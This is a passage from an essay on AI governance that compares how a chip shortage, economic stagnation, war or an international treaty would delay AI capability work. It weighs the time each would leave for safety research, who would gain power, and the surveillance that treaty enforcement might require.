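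An unforeseen breakthrough could end any of these delays. Suppose that in year 10 someone finds a method that saves three years of capability work at full speed. If all research is running at half speed, the threshold comes in year 14, with more than half of the safety work still undone. If a treaty has instead halted capability work for those 10 years, the threshold comes in year 17, two years after the safety methods are ready. The treaty does better because safety researchers have worked at full speed throughout. But if the new method needed so little computing power that nobody could police it, the treaty might not last until year 10.

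How AI research resumes after a war depends on who wins and what they fear next. Governments that had just fought might treat AI as a weapon and restart work on it in secret, led by military laboratories. Capability research would then return sooner than cooperation on safety.

### Who pays, and who gains a lead

A ten-year general stagnation would harm people alive today more than a ten-year selective halt. Both would delay the medicine that superintelligence might bring, but stagnation would also slow ordinary medical research and economic growth. Poor countries would lose most from slower growth. Stagnation would give no developer an obvious lead, although governments that protected their military research from cuts might pull ahead of companies that depend on investors.

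A chip shortage benefits those who already own chips. Large cloud companies can keep training models while universities and small firms pay higher prices or go without. Many independent safety researchers work at universities and nonprofits, so the shortage could shift power towards a few companies and stop some of the people best placed to check them from doing so. A war would kill people and destroy wealth where it was fought, and could put a neutral country with intact factories in the lead.

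A treaty most directly hurts AI companies, their investors, and the people who would have benefited from better models. It could also make an existing lead less valuable. The American lead over China, perhaps six or seven months, would matter little after a ten-year halt in which both sides had studied the same published methods. The governments that enforce the treaty would gain power over everyone else, since they would decide who may own chips and which research may continue.

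Strict enforcement could require far more surveillance than today's AI laws do. Bostrom has argued that if some technology let small groups destroy civilisation, every state would need "the machinery necessary for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that this reasoning lets a small probability of disaster outweigh political liberty. A commenter replied that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and global government, and the essay's author accepted that Bostrom presents the threat as one reason for such controls, not as a final verdict.

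Monitoring home computers would come much closer to surveillance of every citizen than inspecting large data centres does. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that better surveillance and lie detection could help countries cooperate but could also make a totalitarian government permanent. If countries built such tools to enforce a treaty that gave them more time to work on alignment, whoever governed after the treaty ended might inherit them. An accidental delay does not by itself lead governments to build these tools, though a government at war might build them anyway.

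The table compares the four causes for a delay of the same length.

| Cause | Time for safety | Overhang | Control over the ending | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | Some, mainly for research that needs few chips | No spare chips, perhaps some untested algorithms | Little, but new factories give years of warning | High prices; owners of chips gain power |
| General stagnation | Little for alignment, more for laws and institutions | Very little | Almost none; a breakthrough could end it without warning | Slower medicine and growth; possibly angrier politics |
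| War | Little, since secrecy and military aims come first | Few spare chips, perhaps secret methods | Very little; it depends on who wins | Deaths and destruction; neutral countries or victors may gain the lead |
| Treaty | Most, if alignment research continues and has strong enough models | Large if chips and algorithms keep improving, small if the treaty restricts them | Most, unless someone defects or needs few chips | Postponed benefits, surveillance and concentrated power |
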